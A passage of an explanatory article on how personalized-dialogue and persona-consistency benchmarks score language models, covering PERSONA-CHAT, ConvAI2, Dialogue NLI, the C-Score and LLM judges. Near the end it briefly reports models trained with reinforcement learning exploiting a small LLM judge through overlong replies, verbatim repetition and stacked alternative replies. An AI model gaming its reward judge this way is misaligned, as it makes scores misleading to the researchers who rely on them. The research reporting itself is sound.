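# Benchmarks for personalized dialogue and persona consistency in language models, and what they measure

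## What is being tested when a conversation is personalized?

Personalized dialogue is a field of research on conversational software whose replies depend on facts about one of the speakers. Today that software is almost always a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To compare models, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test conversations with a rule for scoring each reply. PERSONA-CHAT, one of the first benchmarks for personalized dialogue, came out in 2018. The field has since moved from small-talk chatbots to commercial assistants that store notes about their users for years, but much of the test material still derives from PERSONA-CHAT.

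### The model's character and the user's preferences

A conversation can be personalized with facts about either speaker. In one line of work, researchers give the model a persona, usually a few sentences describing a character, and the model has to speak as that character. If the persona includes owning a cat, the model should not later claim that it has never had a pet. In the other line of work, the system has a user profile, which contains the user's preferences and other facts about them, and should adapt its replies accordingly, for instance by leaving meat out of the recipes it offers a vegetarian.

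*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the model is given a persona, from personalization, in which the persona describes the user. Other researchers use one term for both. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 systems from 2021 to 2023 under the term "personalized dialogue". Ten gave the model a persona, six modeled the user, and one did both.

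The speaker's persona and facts about the user both hold throughout a conversation, but they need different tests. Contradicting the persona is always a mistake, whereas many requests have nothing to do with a given fact about the user. Work on the user's side therefore often involves selecting the parts of a profile relevant to the latest message, as Chen and colleagues observe, or inferring the profile itself.

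### How user profiles grew out of invented characters

Research on adapting to users started from the character datasets largely because little else was available. Messaging platforms hold plenty of long personal conversations, but these are proprietary, and Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, considered a public release implausible on privacy grounds. Invented characters avoid this problem. For PERSONA-CHAT, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, paired up crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), gave each a made-up persona and asked them to get to know each other. For the chat partner, each persona is a user profile. The researchers also used the personas this way, testing models with no persona, with the model's own, with the partner's, and with both.

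Xu, Szlam and Weston then built Multi-Session Chat from the 1,155 PERSONA-CHAT personas, using the old dialogues as the first session. Crowdworkers continued the conversations for up to four more sessions, pretending that hours or days had passed. Between sessions, workers in a separate task summarized the important points about each speaker. The researchers treated these summaries as extensions of the personas, which made a persona something close to a memory of one's partner.

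Summaries of earlier sessions helped a model predict how people resume a conversation. Xu, Szlam and Weston measured this with perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the words a person actually wrote. On the opening lines of the second session, perplexity was 9.96 without any history, 8.40 with a summary of the speaker's own facts, 7.66 with a summary of the partner's facts, and 6.98 with both. The differences were much smaller over the session as a whole. The partner in these summaries is a character, and the crowdworker who plays it in session three may not be the one who played it in session two.

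A year later Xu, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory*, complained that most persona datasets tested only whether the chatbot kept to its own character, not whether it remembered what it should about the user. Their Chinese dataset, DuLeMon, was supposed to fix this. But its personas, including the users', are mostly translations and rewrites of PERSONA-CHAT's, and the chatbot has access to part of the user's persona in only 3,001 of the 27,501 dialogues. The instructions also barred crowdworkers from chat irrelevant to the information they had received. That leaves little room for exchanges in which the chatbot has information about the user but should not bring it up.

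*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) traces most datasets in the area back to PERSONA-CHAT and its competition version, ConvAI2. Multi-Session Chat is still used to test memory. *G-Long* (2026) samples 500 of its dialogues to measure how well a system retains a user's preferences and past experiences, and *AgentMemBench* (2026) uses 50 of its conversations to compare memory strategies.

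### From a remark to a reply

A deployed assistant keeps the user's profile in a memory, and the system adds text from that memory to the model's input. In the common designs, the model itself is the same for every user, so its only information about a particular user is the text in that input.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and one day asks the assistant for audio to fall asleep to.

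The system must first extract the preference from an earlier conversation, usually without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit request to remember something, which the researchers detected by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said.

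Extraction can also get facts about users wrong. When Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list users' stable traits from their conversations, human annotators were unsure about many of the results. The most common fault was overgeneralization. The model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another case, it inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

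Next, the system saves what it has extracted. In the chatbot that Xu, Gou and colleagues built to accompany DuLeMon, a classifier marks the clauses that contain personal information. A new clause replaces a stored one if they mean nearly the same thing. Otherwise, the system adds it to the list. ChatGPT's memory also began as a list, in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from mid-2026, describes the newer arrangement, in which a background process goes through many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. For example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one after the date passes.

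When a request arrives, the system has to choose what stored information to add to it. The crude option is to add everything. The alternative is retrieval, in which the system converts the request and each stored sentence into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then adds the stored sentences closest to the request. A request for sleep audio may well retrieve the user's preference for rhythmic music, because both are things to listen to. But as Zhang, Liu and August point out, a stored fact can resemble a request without being relevant to the answer, and a fact that seems unrelated can change what the answer should be. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a more selective approach, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response, but the page gives no rule for deciding when that is.

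Last, the model writes a reply from the combined text. By now the liking for strong rhythm sits next to the request for sleep audio, and the model has to settle how much weight to give it. (There is also a design that skips the pasting: developers train the user's preferences into the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues note that this often ends in overfitted personalization, so the question of weight does not go away.)

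A benchmark can enter this path at any point. Some test whether a system can find a fact from twenty sessions ago. Feng and colleagues hand the preferences to the model directly and test only the last step, and for that step they use a notation that is convenient for the rest of the subject:

- *m* is the memory, a set of stored preferences. A stored preference is a like, dislike or habit of the user that the system has kept or that the user stated earlier in the conversation.
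- *q* is the user's current request.
- *i* is the true intent: what the user wants from this request, whether or not the words say it fully.
- *r* is the reply.

The model receives *m* and *q* but not *i*, which it has to infer before or while writing *r*. In the example, *m* contains the user's liking for strong rhythm, *q* is the request for sleep audio, and *i* is the goal of falling asleep.

### Four ways to score a reply

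The oldest method compares *r* with a reference reply, typically one that a person wrote in the same conversation. Measures such as F1, BLEU and ROUGE count the words or word sequences the two replies share. These measures are easy to compute and repeatable, but two good replies to the same message may share almost no words. Chen and colleagues cite several studies that found such measures ineffective for open-ended dialogue.

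Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or has no bearing on it (neutral). A model trained for this can check a reply against each sentence of a persona. One common measure, the C-Score, gives 1 for an entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for a contradiction, and adds up the scores for all the persona sentences.

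An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare replies in place of a person. Unlike word-overlap metrics, it can follow written instructions about what to look for, and it has become the main measure in much recent work. *ENGRAM* (2025), for example, uses a judge to decide whether answers about long conversations are correct in meaning, and reports F1 and BLEU as supplements. Researchers have to check each time how closely the judge agrees with people.

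Some evaluations use human ratings. For DuLeMon, three crowdworkers scored replies for coherence, consistency and engagingness. Human rating is slow and expensive, and raters disagree, sometimes a lot. When Zhang, Liu and August asked three annotators whether extracted traits were valid, their agreement was 0.314 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Two ideas of a good reply

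These are methods of measurement, and they leave open what a good reply is. Benchmarks have answered in two ways.

Under the **consistency criterion**, a reply is good if it agrees with the persona or the stored preferences. The comparison runs between *r* and *m*. This is the natural rule for a model playing a character, and it carries over easily to users: PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether assistants follow preferences that users stated earlier. OpenAI words one of its goals for ChatGPT's memory in much the same way, asking that once a user has described a preference, the assistant's later actions be consistent with it. (OpenAI also writes of applying *relevant* preferences, so the company may have something looser in mind.)

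Under the **intent criterion**, a reply *r* is good if it serves the user's true intent *i*, and stored preferences *m* count only as far as they help to work out or satisfy *i*. Feng and colleagues propose this rule for assistants.

Take two possible replies to the user who wants to sleep:

| Reply | Consistency criterion | Intent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A: a playlist of fast tracks with a heavy beat, "since you like strong rhythm" | High, because it matches the stored preference | Low, because it is likely to keep the user awake |
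| B: an hour of rain sounds and slow, quiet piano | Low, because it makes no use of the stored preference | High, because it suits falling asleep |

How much the replies differ in consistency depends on how strict the measure is. Under the C-Score, A would score 1 for restating the preference and B would score 0, because recommending rain sounds neither implies nor denies that the user likes rhythm. Chen and colleagues also describe a looser variant that gives 1 to any reply without a contradiction, so A and B would tie.

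The criteria often give the same result. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a steak recipe fails both, because the stored preference is part of what the user wants. This failure is called under-personalization, which means ignoring stored information that should affect the reply, or giving it too little weight. Reply A shows the opposite fault, over-personalization, which means using stored information where it should not affect the reply, or giving it too much weight.

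Most of the scoring methods can measure either criterion. Human raters answer whichever question they are given, and overlap with a reference depends on what its writer had in mind. An LLM judge given only *m* and *r* can grade consistency; Feng and colleagues also give theirs *q* and *i*, so it can grade intent. NLI suits consistency better because it needs written sentences to compare the reply with. A memory already consists of such sentences, but someone has to write *i* down before NLI can test intent.

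## How did the first benchmarks score consistency with a persona?

Early neural chatbots often contradicted themselves. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) describes one that said it was a lawyer, then said it was a doctor when asked the same question in different words. Such models learned from conversations between thousands of people and imitated a mixture of them. Zhang and colleagues proposed giving the model a written description of its character. They made PERSONA-CHAT to train models this way, and researchers could also check replies against its personas.

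### Collecting the conversations

Crowdworkers first wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five sentences of no more than 15 words, such as "I love the beach". Different workers then rewrote every sentence without its main words, so "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight". Finally, workers chatted in pairs, each playing a random persona, for at least six to eight turns. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages.

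The rewritten personas make it harder for a model to find the right reply just by matching words. People who have just read a persona tend to reuse its words, even if the instructions forbid it. The chat software rejected messages that copied the persona outright, but it allowed looser overlap. In the harder version of the test, the model therefore gets the rewritten persona, while the conversation comes from people who saw the original.

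In an early trial, the crowdworkers talked about their own personas too much. Zhang and colleagues then told them to both ask and answer questions, which seemed to help. But in the finished dataset, ranking models that saw the partner's persona were no better at finding the right next message, and the researchers suspected that most speakers were still focusing on themselves.

### Perplexity, F1 and hits@1

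The benchmark has three automatic measures, and all of them compare the model with the person who wrote the next message.

The first is perplexity. If the message has *m* words and the model gave the word *w*ᵢ the probability *p*(*w*ᵢ), then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ) )

A perplexity of 38 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick from 38 equally likely words.

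F1 measures the word overlap between a reply the model wrote itself and the person's message. Precision *P* is the share of the model's words that also occur in the person's message, recall *R* is the share of the person's words that also occur in the model's reply, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

For hits@1, the model has to pick the real next message from a list that also contains 19 random messages from other dialogues, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

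Much of the benefit of a persona on hits@1 came from words shared between the persona and the right message. A simple word-matching system picked the right message 21.4% of the time without a persona, 41.0% with the original persona, and 20.7% with the rewritten one. A trained model that finds the persona sentences closest to the conversation scored 31.8% without a persona, 50.9% with the original, and 35.4% with the rewritten one. None of the three measures directly measures whether a reply contradicts the persona.

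### What the human partners thought

Zhang and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with the models, without telling them that the partner was a program. Each worker then rated the partner's fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. Last came a persona-detection test, in which the worker saw two personas, the partner's and a random one, and guessed which was the partner's. Each system had 100 conversations. These are the results for the best type of model, with human partners for comparison:

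| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Model with a persona | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Another person | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |

The researchers concluded that personas made models more consistent but not more engaging. The evidence for better consistency is weak, because ratings varied so much (the standard deviations are about 1.3) that a difference of 0.08 over 100 conversations could easily be due to chance. The drop in engagingness is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is more likely to be real. The clearest effect is on persona detection.

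The consistency rating and persona detection measure different things. Workers rated consistency before they had seen the persona, and the example in their instructions was a speaker who says they have a dog and later says they have no pets. A chatbot that reveals little about itself can do well on consistency but not on persona detection, because workers can only recognize a persona that has come up in the conversation.

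Talking about itself may also have made a model less responsive to its partner's interests. When Zhang and colleagues tried to work out the human's persona from the model's messages alone, they did better with the model that had no persona, perhaps because it talked less about itself.

### The 2018 contest

In 2018 PERSONA-CHAT became the basis of ConvAI2, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). The organizers ranked 23 entries on the three automatic measures, using unpublished dialogues with 100 new personas. They invited the top seven teams to a round with human judges, and six took part. After a chat of four to six turns, crowdworkers rated how much they had enjoyed it on a scale from 1 to 4.

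The company Hugging Face won the automatic round on every measure, with a perplexity of 16.28, an F1 of 19.5% and 80.7% on hits@1. A team called Lost in Conversation came sixth, with 17.1% on hits@1. But the crowdworkers preferred talking to Lost in Conversation's model, by 3.11 to 2.68, and that decided the contest. (Human partners got 3.48.)

The organizers could not explain this at first. They counted message lengths, rare words and repetitions, and found no clear relationship with the ratings. Then two annotators reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which system had produced them. The annotators agreed with the crowdworkers and often commented that Hugging Face's model asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Dinan and colleagues tentatively concluded that this was why Hugging Face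 lost the contest. The automatic measures could not have detected the problem because they scored one reply at a time.

Hugging Face's model was also the easiest to identify by its persona. Crowdworkers picked the right persona 98% of the time, compared with 96% for human partners and 90% for Lost in Conversation. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), the team's paper, describes ranking candidate replies partly with a classifier trained to recognize the right next message. Giving the classifier more weight keeps replies closer to the persona but makes the conversation less varied. Another entry, at the bottom of the table, scored 93% on persona detection but 1.6 out of 4 for enjoyment. The organizers had often seen models repeat persona sentences almost word for word, and thought this might make the persona easier to detect but the chat less engaging.

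The contest revealed a weakness in F1. The organizers found that a program could score 19.6%, just above Hugging Face's entry, by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like". They had made this reply by stringing together frequent words from the training data.

Human evaluation had problems too. Volunteers also talked to the models on Facebook Messenger and Telegram, and one gave 5 out of 5 to a conversation that consisted mostly of the word "Bye". The organizers threw out the volunteers' ratings because so many of these chats were senseless or offensive.

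### Turning contradictions into a classification problem

Dinan and colleagues believed that contradictions had also lowered the scores, such as when a character says they love running and a moment later says they are not very athletic. They suggested a possible solution in Dialogue NLI, a dataset that Welleck and colleagues had built from PERSONA-CHAT.

Most of its labels come from a procedure based on fact triples. Crowdworkers reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a subject, a relation and an object, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program then looked at the messages of speakers who had this sentence in their persona. If a message contained the object, "dog", or closely resembled the persona sentence, it received the same triple. The label for a pair of sentences follows from their triples:

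- A pair is an entailment if both sentences have the same triple.
- A pair is a contradiction if the relation flips (liking and disliking cooking), if the object changes where the rules allow only one (short and tall), or if a number changes (three sisters and four sisters).
- A pair is neutral if one sentence is a message without a triple, such as a greeting, if the two facts occur together in a persona, or if they concern separate matters, such as a car and a pet.

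These definitions are looser than those in logic. A message about needing to focus for chess tournaments counts as entailing "i like to play chess". Contradiction covers any two sentences that the same character is unlikely to say, so looking forward to a basketball game contradicts not liking to attend sporting events. Two different favorite foods also contradict each other under the rules for changed objects. Three annotators checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two agreed with the automatic label for 12,376 (75%). The best classifier reached 88% accuracy on all test pairs and 92% on those the annotators had confirmed.

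Welleck and colleagues then used this classifier to correct a dialogue model. The model gives each candidate reply *i* a score *s*ᵢ, with *s*₁ for the reply in first place and *s*ₖ for the one in place *k*. The classifier compares every candidate with every persona sentence. If it finds no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score *c*ᵢ is 0. Otherwise *c*ᵢ is the classifier's highest confidence in any contradiction it found. The new score is

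*s*ᵢ(new) = *s*ᵢ − λ(*s*₁ − *s*ₖ)*c*ᵢ

The constant λ controls the size of the penalty. With λ = 1 and full confidence, a contradicting reply in first place drops to the level of the one in place *k*. Suppose that the persona includes "I love country music", that λ = 1 and *k* = 4, and that the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate reply | Old score | *c* | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
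| "I hate country music." | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| "Do you like country music?" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "I really like country." | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| "What do you do for fun?" | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

The penalty for the contradicting reply is (0.26 − 0.14) × 0.9 = 0.108. This moves the reply from first to third place, and the model's output is now a question to its partner about country music.

To test the method, the researchers collected moments in PERSONA-CHAT where the person's real message restates a fact from the persona. The model had to rank this message among 30 others: ten that stated the same fact, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random. Re-ranking reduced the share of cases in which a contradicting message came first from 32.5% to 8.96% for things the character has, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for attributes.

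The classifier had an advantage on this test because the contradicting candidates came from the same system of triples as its training data. The test also has no cases where the persona is irrelevant, since the right reply always states a persona fact. Re-ranking had a smaller effect in live conversations, where crowdworkers marked 23% of the original model's messages as contradictions and 19% after re-ranking (25% and 16% after statistically correcting for strict and lenient raters).

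Better language models did not solve the problem on their own. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, ran three stronger chatbots on this test, including Hugging Face's contest entry, and all three ranked a contradicting reply first in 42% to 47% of cases. Their remedy needs no contradiction labels. It comes from pragmatics, the study of how speakers and listeners reason about each other's intentions. As the chatbot writes, the method simulates a listener who guesses which of three personas the speaker has, the true one or one of two others. Each possible next word *u* then gets a new probability:

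*p*(new)(*u*) ∝ *L*(*u*)^α × *p*(*u*)

Here *p*(*u*) is the chatbot's original probability for the word, and *L*(*u*) is the probability that the listener assigns to the true persona after hearing it. Words that help identify the persona get a bonus, and α controls its size. This method reduced the share of first-place replies that were contradictions to 20–25%, and adding an NLI classifier reduced it to 5–7%.

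The chatbot now in effect optimizes for persona detection, and with a large α it optimizes for little else. For a character with five cats and a construction job, the reply degenerated into "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets". The setting used in the main experiments did not cause this, and human judges found those replies somewhat more consistent than the original chatbot's and about equally engaging.

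### Adding up the labels

For re-ranking, the classifier only has to spot contradictions. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, also gave credit for entailments, and the result was the C-Score. For a reply *u* and a persona with the sentences *p*₁ to *p*ₘ,

C(*u*) = NLI(*u*, *p*₁) + NLI(*u*, *p*₂) + … + NLI(*u*, *p*ₘ)

where each term is 1, 0 or −1, depending on the label. The partner's message does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference to the score whether the reply fits the conversation.

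For example, suppose a chatbot's partner writes, "My grandmother died last week, so I haven't felt like talking much." The first column of the table contains the chatbot's persona, and the other two show how a correct classifier would score two possible replies.

| Persona sentence | "I'm a nurse, and I love hiking with my two dogs." | "I'm so sorry. Were you close to her?" |
|---|---|---|
| I have two dogs. | 1 | 0 |
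| I work as a nurse. | 1 | 0 |
| I love hiking. | 1 | 0 |
| I am a vegetarian. | 0 | 0 |
| **C-Score** | **3** | **0** |

Real models have produced similar replies. Lee, Lee and Gan (2021), in *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning*, trained models both to reply and to reconstruct the persona from the conversation. When a partner said their mother was a doctor, one of these models answered, "sure, i pick him up for church every sunday with my ford pickup". The reply makes no sense in the conversation, but it contains two facts from the persona. The models had higher C-Scores than the earlier method they were based on, but their perplexity got worse as the persona task received more weight. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the chatbot with the imaginary listener responded to a recovering alcoholic by bringing up its job and calling itself a workaholic. The person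 in the original dialogue had offered congratulations without using the persona.

Human-written replies averaged only 0.33 in the test by Lin and colleagues. That is about one matching persona sentence for every three messages, even though these people had a character to play. If human conversation is the standard, a model can therefore score too high as well as too low, but researchers generally treat a higher C-Score as better. The three chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested had averages of 0.45, 0.86 and 0.85 before any correction, and the authors counted a further rise as an improvement. (The two papers may have used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough.)

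Lin and colleagues defended the measure by noting that it agreed with human ratings of consistency. This was an advantage over perplexity, on which their own model did worst even though raters found it the most consistent. But the raters, like the classifier, had to give 1 for a consistent reply, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a contradiction. Their agreement suggests that the classifier applies these labels much as people do, but it does not show whether a reply scored 1 is better than one scored 0.

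A model can also get a good C-Score without being very sensitive to contradictions. In *BoB*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with BoB, a model they had trained to make contradicting sentences less likely. The models' C-Scores were close, at 15.9 for GPT-2 and 17.2 for BoB on the paper's scale. The researchers also measured each model's perplexity on replies that contradicted the persona and on replies that agreed with it. The difference was 76 points for BoB and only 8 for GPT-2. They suspected that models like GPT-2 mostly copy words from the persona.

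LLM judges have since taken over part of this work, but researchers still use the C-Score. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* extends it to whole dialogues by averaging the scores of a speaker's messages.

### Conversations in which the persona rarely comes up

The harm the C-Score can do depends on how often a good reply relates to the persona. In PERSONA-CHAT it often does, because two strangers with a handful of facts each are trying to get acquainted within a few turns. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call such material persona-dense in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*. Everyday conversation is mostly persona-sparse: few messages reveal anything about the speaker's persona. The researchers warned that models trained on persona-dense data tend to learn to display the persona in every reply.

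Zheng and colleagues used 5.44 million dialogues from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with the speakers' gender, location and interests as personas. For testing, they drew 10,000 dialogues at random and selected another 521 in which the context invites speakers to reveal something about themselves, such as their gender. Song and colleagues later had five annotators check samples from both test sets. The annotators found that only 1% of the replies in the random set were related to the persona, compared with 28% in the selected set. Zheng and colleagues had earlier used a word-matching script that flagged about 16% of all their dialogues as persona-related. The exact share therefore depends on the method, but by either method most dialogues are unrelated to the persona.

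Zheng and colleagues built a model with an adjustable persona weight, from none to full. Three annotators rated its replies and human replies from 0 to 2. On the random set, the model with full persona weight scored 1.248 for consistency with the persona, well above the human replies (1.015). For coherence with the conversation, it scored 1.303, compared with 1.758 for the human replies and 1.535 for the same model without the persona. The researchers presented the better-than-human consistency as further proof that their model could express rich persona features, but it looks more like a fault given the loss of coherence.

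The ratings for the other test set, where the context invited personal information, support this reading. The consistency score of human replies rose from 1.015 to 1.423, because people brought up their personas when there was a reason to. The score of the model with full persona weight barely changed, from 1.248 to 1.268.

Sparse data also shrinks the differences between models. On PERSONA-CHAT, Song and colleagues found that BoB outperformed five other models on every measure. Annotators rated persona consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, and the models' ratings ranged from 0.05 for the weakest to 0.60 for BoB. On the random Weibo set, the ratings of the four models they compared were all between −0.03 and 0.02, and no model was consistently ahead. The model by Zheng and colleagues had the lowest C-Score of the four but the highest rating for relevance to the conversation, at 3.02 on a five-point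 scale, only slightly above BoB's 2.98. On the set chosen to elicit personas, BoB again led on most measures.

Song and colleagues suggest that on random data the task had become ordinary dialogue. They rated 100 replies per model. At a rate of 1%, a person writing 100 replies would have mentioned the persona in about one of them.

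## How is persona consistency tested in current language models?

The first benchmarks checked single replies against a persona of about five short sentences. Current models can stay in character for dozens of turns, and their personas may run to several hundred words. Researchers now also use models to stand in for people, such as patients for trainee therapists, students for teaching software, or participants in social science studies. A simulated patient who recovers from depression after one kind remark is not useful for training therapists, even if the conversation is pleasant.

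An NLI classifier like the one trained on Dialogue NLI compares two sentences at a time, while an LLM judge can check a response against the whole persona at once and explain its verdict. But the LLM's verdict depends on how its instructions are worded and on which model is used as the judge.

A high score on such a test might support any of three claims:

- The model does not contradict itself.
- The model resembles the person described.
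- The model is a good partner in conversation.

A model can avoid contradicting itself without portraying its assigned persona. For example, it could answer every question with "I'd rather not say", or tell a coherent life story that doesn't match that persona.

Two benchmarks from 2024 mainly measure how closely a model resembles its assigned persona. InCharacter interviews a role-played character with questions from psychological tests and compares the resulting profile with an outside reference for that character. PersonaGym questions a model in situations chosen to suit its persona. LLM judges score the answers from 1 to 5 on five tasks, and the PersonaScore is the average over the tasks and 200 personas (*PsyAgent*, 2026). According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), ten models scored between 3.64 (Claude 3 Haiku) and 4.51 (GPT-4.5) on PersonaGym's 10,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 tied with the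 much weaker Llama 3 8B. Either general ability matters little for this task or the score does not distinguish between good role-players. *Beyond Recall* also notes that a model can maintain a persona's voice and stated preferences without predicting what such a person would do in a new situation.

### Checking every line

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models in three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a particular learning style, and a patient in therapy. Another model played the other chat partner, the teacher or the therapist. The conversations ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct acted as judge, giving verdicts *J* of 1 (consistent) or 0 (inconsistent), which were used to calculate three measures.

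**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each of the speaker's lines *r*₁ to *r*_T with the persona *P*:

C(prompt) = (1/T) × Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)

**Line-to-line consistency** compares each line with everything the speaker said before. One conflict is enough for a 0:

C(line) = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min *J*(*r*ₛ, *r*ₜ), with the minimum over all earlier lines *s* < *t*

If only the fourth of five lines conflicts with an earlier one, the score is 3/4. The judge does not see the persona here, so a speaker with an entirely wrong biography can get a perfect score.

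At each point in the conversation, the speaker answers five multiple-choice questions about the persona. **Q&A consistency** is the share of correct answers.

For two of the models, prompt-to-line consistency fell gradually as conversations got longer, while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that once a model has drifted from its persona, the lines that contradict it agree with one another.

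For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge reads each line without the conversation around it. One persona was Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery. The model playing him said that he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge marked this as a contradiction, along with his next line, about a rescue. When his partner asked how he had got involved with the non-profit, Ethan described a mentor and five years of work there. The judge passed this line because it suited his love of nature, although the earlier conversation showed that he was still telling the false story.

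### Does the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty annotators rate lines from 1 to 6 and counted 4 or more as consistent. On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with the annotators in 75% of cases for open conversation, 90% for students and 88% for patients. The annotators agreed with each other in only 71% to 75% of cases, and their Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's, was between 0.21 and 0.26 for the three roles. The averages in the paper's text are lower than those in its tables, but in both, the judge agreed with the annotators more often on average than they agreed with each other. However, such low agreement between annotators makes their ratings a weak standard. On the Q&A measure, the judge and annotators agreed only about half the time in open conversation.

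Some of the published verdicts are wrong. In a lesson on Greek mythology, the student was supposed to connect ideas from different subjects and did so in all five lines. For three of those lines, the judge's explanation was that the line fitted the student's learning style, but its answer was YES, the code for a contradiction. The conversation scored 0.4 but should have scored 1 according to the judge's own explanations.

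### When the score becomes the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues next trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be more consistent. The model first learned to imitate the collected dialogues. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce output that earns a high score, called the reward. The reward here was prompt-to-line consistency. The table gives the model's prompt-to-line consistency at each stage.

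| Role | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

For the chat partner, all of the improvement came from imitation. Llama imitated dialogues from three models, one of which, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already scored 0.96 in this role, so Llama may have just learned to talk more like Mistral. This may also have made its conversations less varied, since the researchers had found Llama's original conversations much more varied than Mistral's. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference for students and patients. The patient role is also hard for larger models. In a small sample, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B scored above 0.97 as chat partners but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients.

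The same judge gave the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts. The paper mentions that human ratings confirmed the improvement but gives no separate figures for them.

The reward doesn't take the partner's message into account, so the model isn't penalized for ignoring a question as long as its line suits the persona. In one sample conversation from before the training, Anaís, a social work student who likes to cook, talks to a chef. She mentions bridging cultural gaps in three of her five lines, and the chef keeps repeating the phrase back to her. The conversation received a perfect score and every line fits her persona, but the discussion doesn't progress.

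The reward also counts any change in a character as a fault, so a patient who slowly gets better in therapy would lose points. The paper acknowledges that its method may penalize justified shifts.

There is little evidence on whether the trained model is a good conversation partner. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations with the model in each role. As the chat partner, it scored 84% for engagement. As the patient, it scored 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for informativeness. There are no such ratings for the original model, so it is unclear whether training caused these results.

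In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to exploit the small LLM judge that supplied their training reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details of the conversation for no reason, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Better filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers had not used for training because of its cost.

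*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that takes the conversation into account. The judge is given a user's history and two replies, one by the real user and one by the model, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the human's. The reward stops rising at 5, because a model that seems far more human than the real user is probably exploiting a weakness in the judge. Prompt-to-line consistency has no such limit, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure how consistent real people would be.

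### Interrogating the character

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) did measure this with 63 people. It also tested persona agents, which are models or services that speak as a given person, in eight groups of ten personas each. One group used the model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained.

The procedure borrows from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The questioner first asks the agent ten questions about matters such as age, work and family. It then asks 40 more, each building on earlier answers, so the agent cannot simply look up every answer in its persona. A second model picks out checkable claims, such as the course a lecturer says they teach, and the questioner searches the web for them. At the end, the questioner repeats the first ten questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluates the whole record for three kinds of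 consistency.

**Internal consistency** combines two rates. Non-contradiction is the share of answers that do not conflict with what the agent said before, and cooperativeness is the share of turns with a substantive answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

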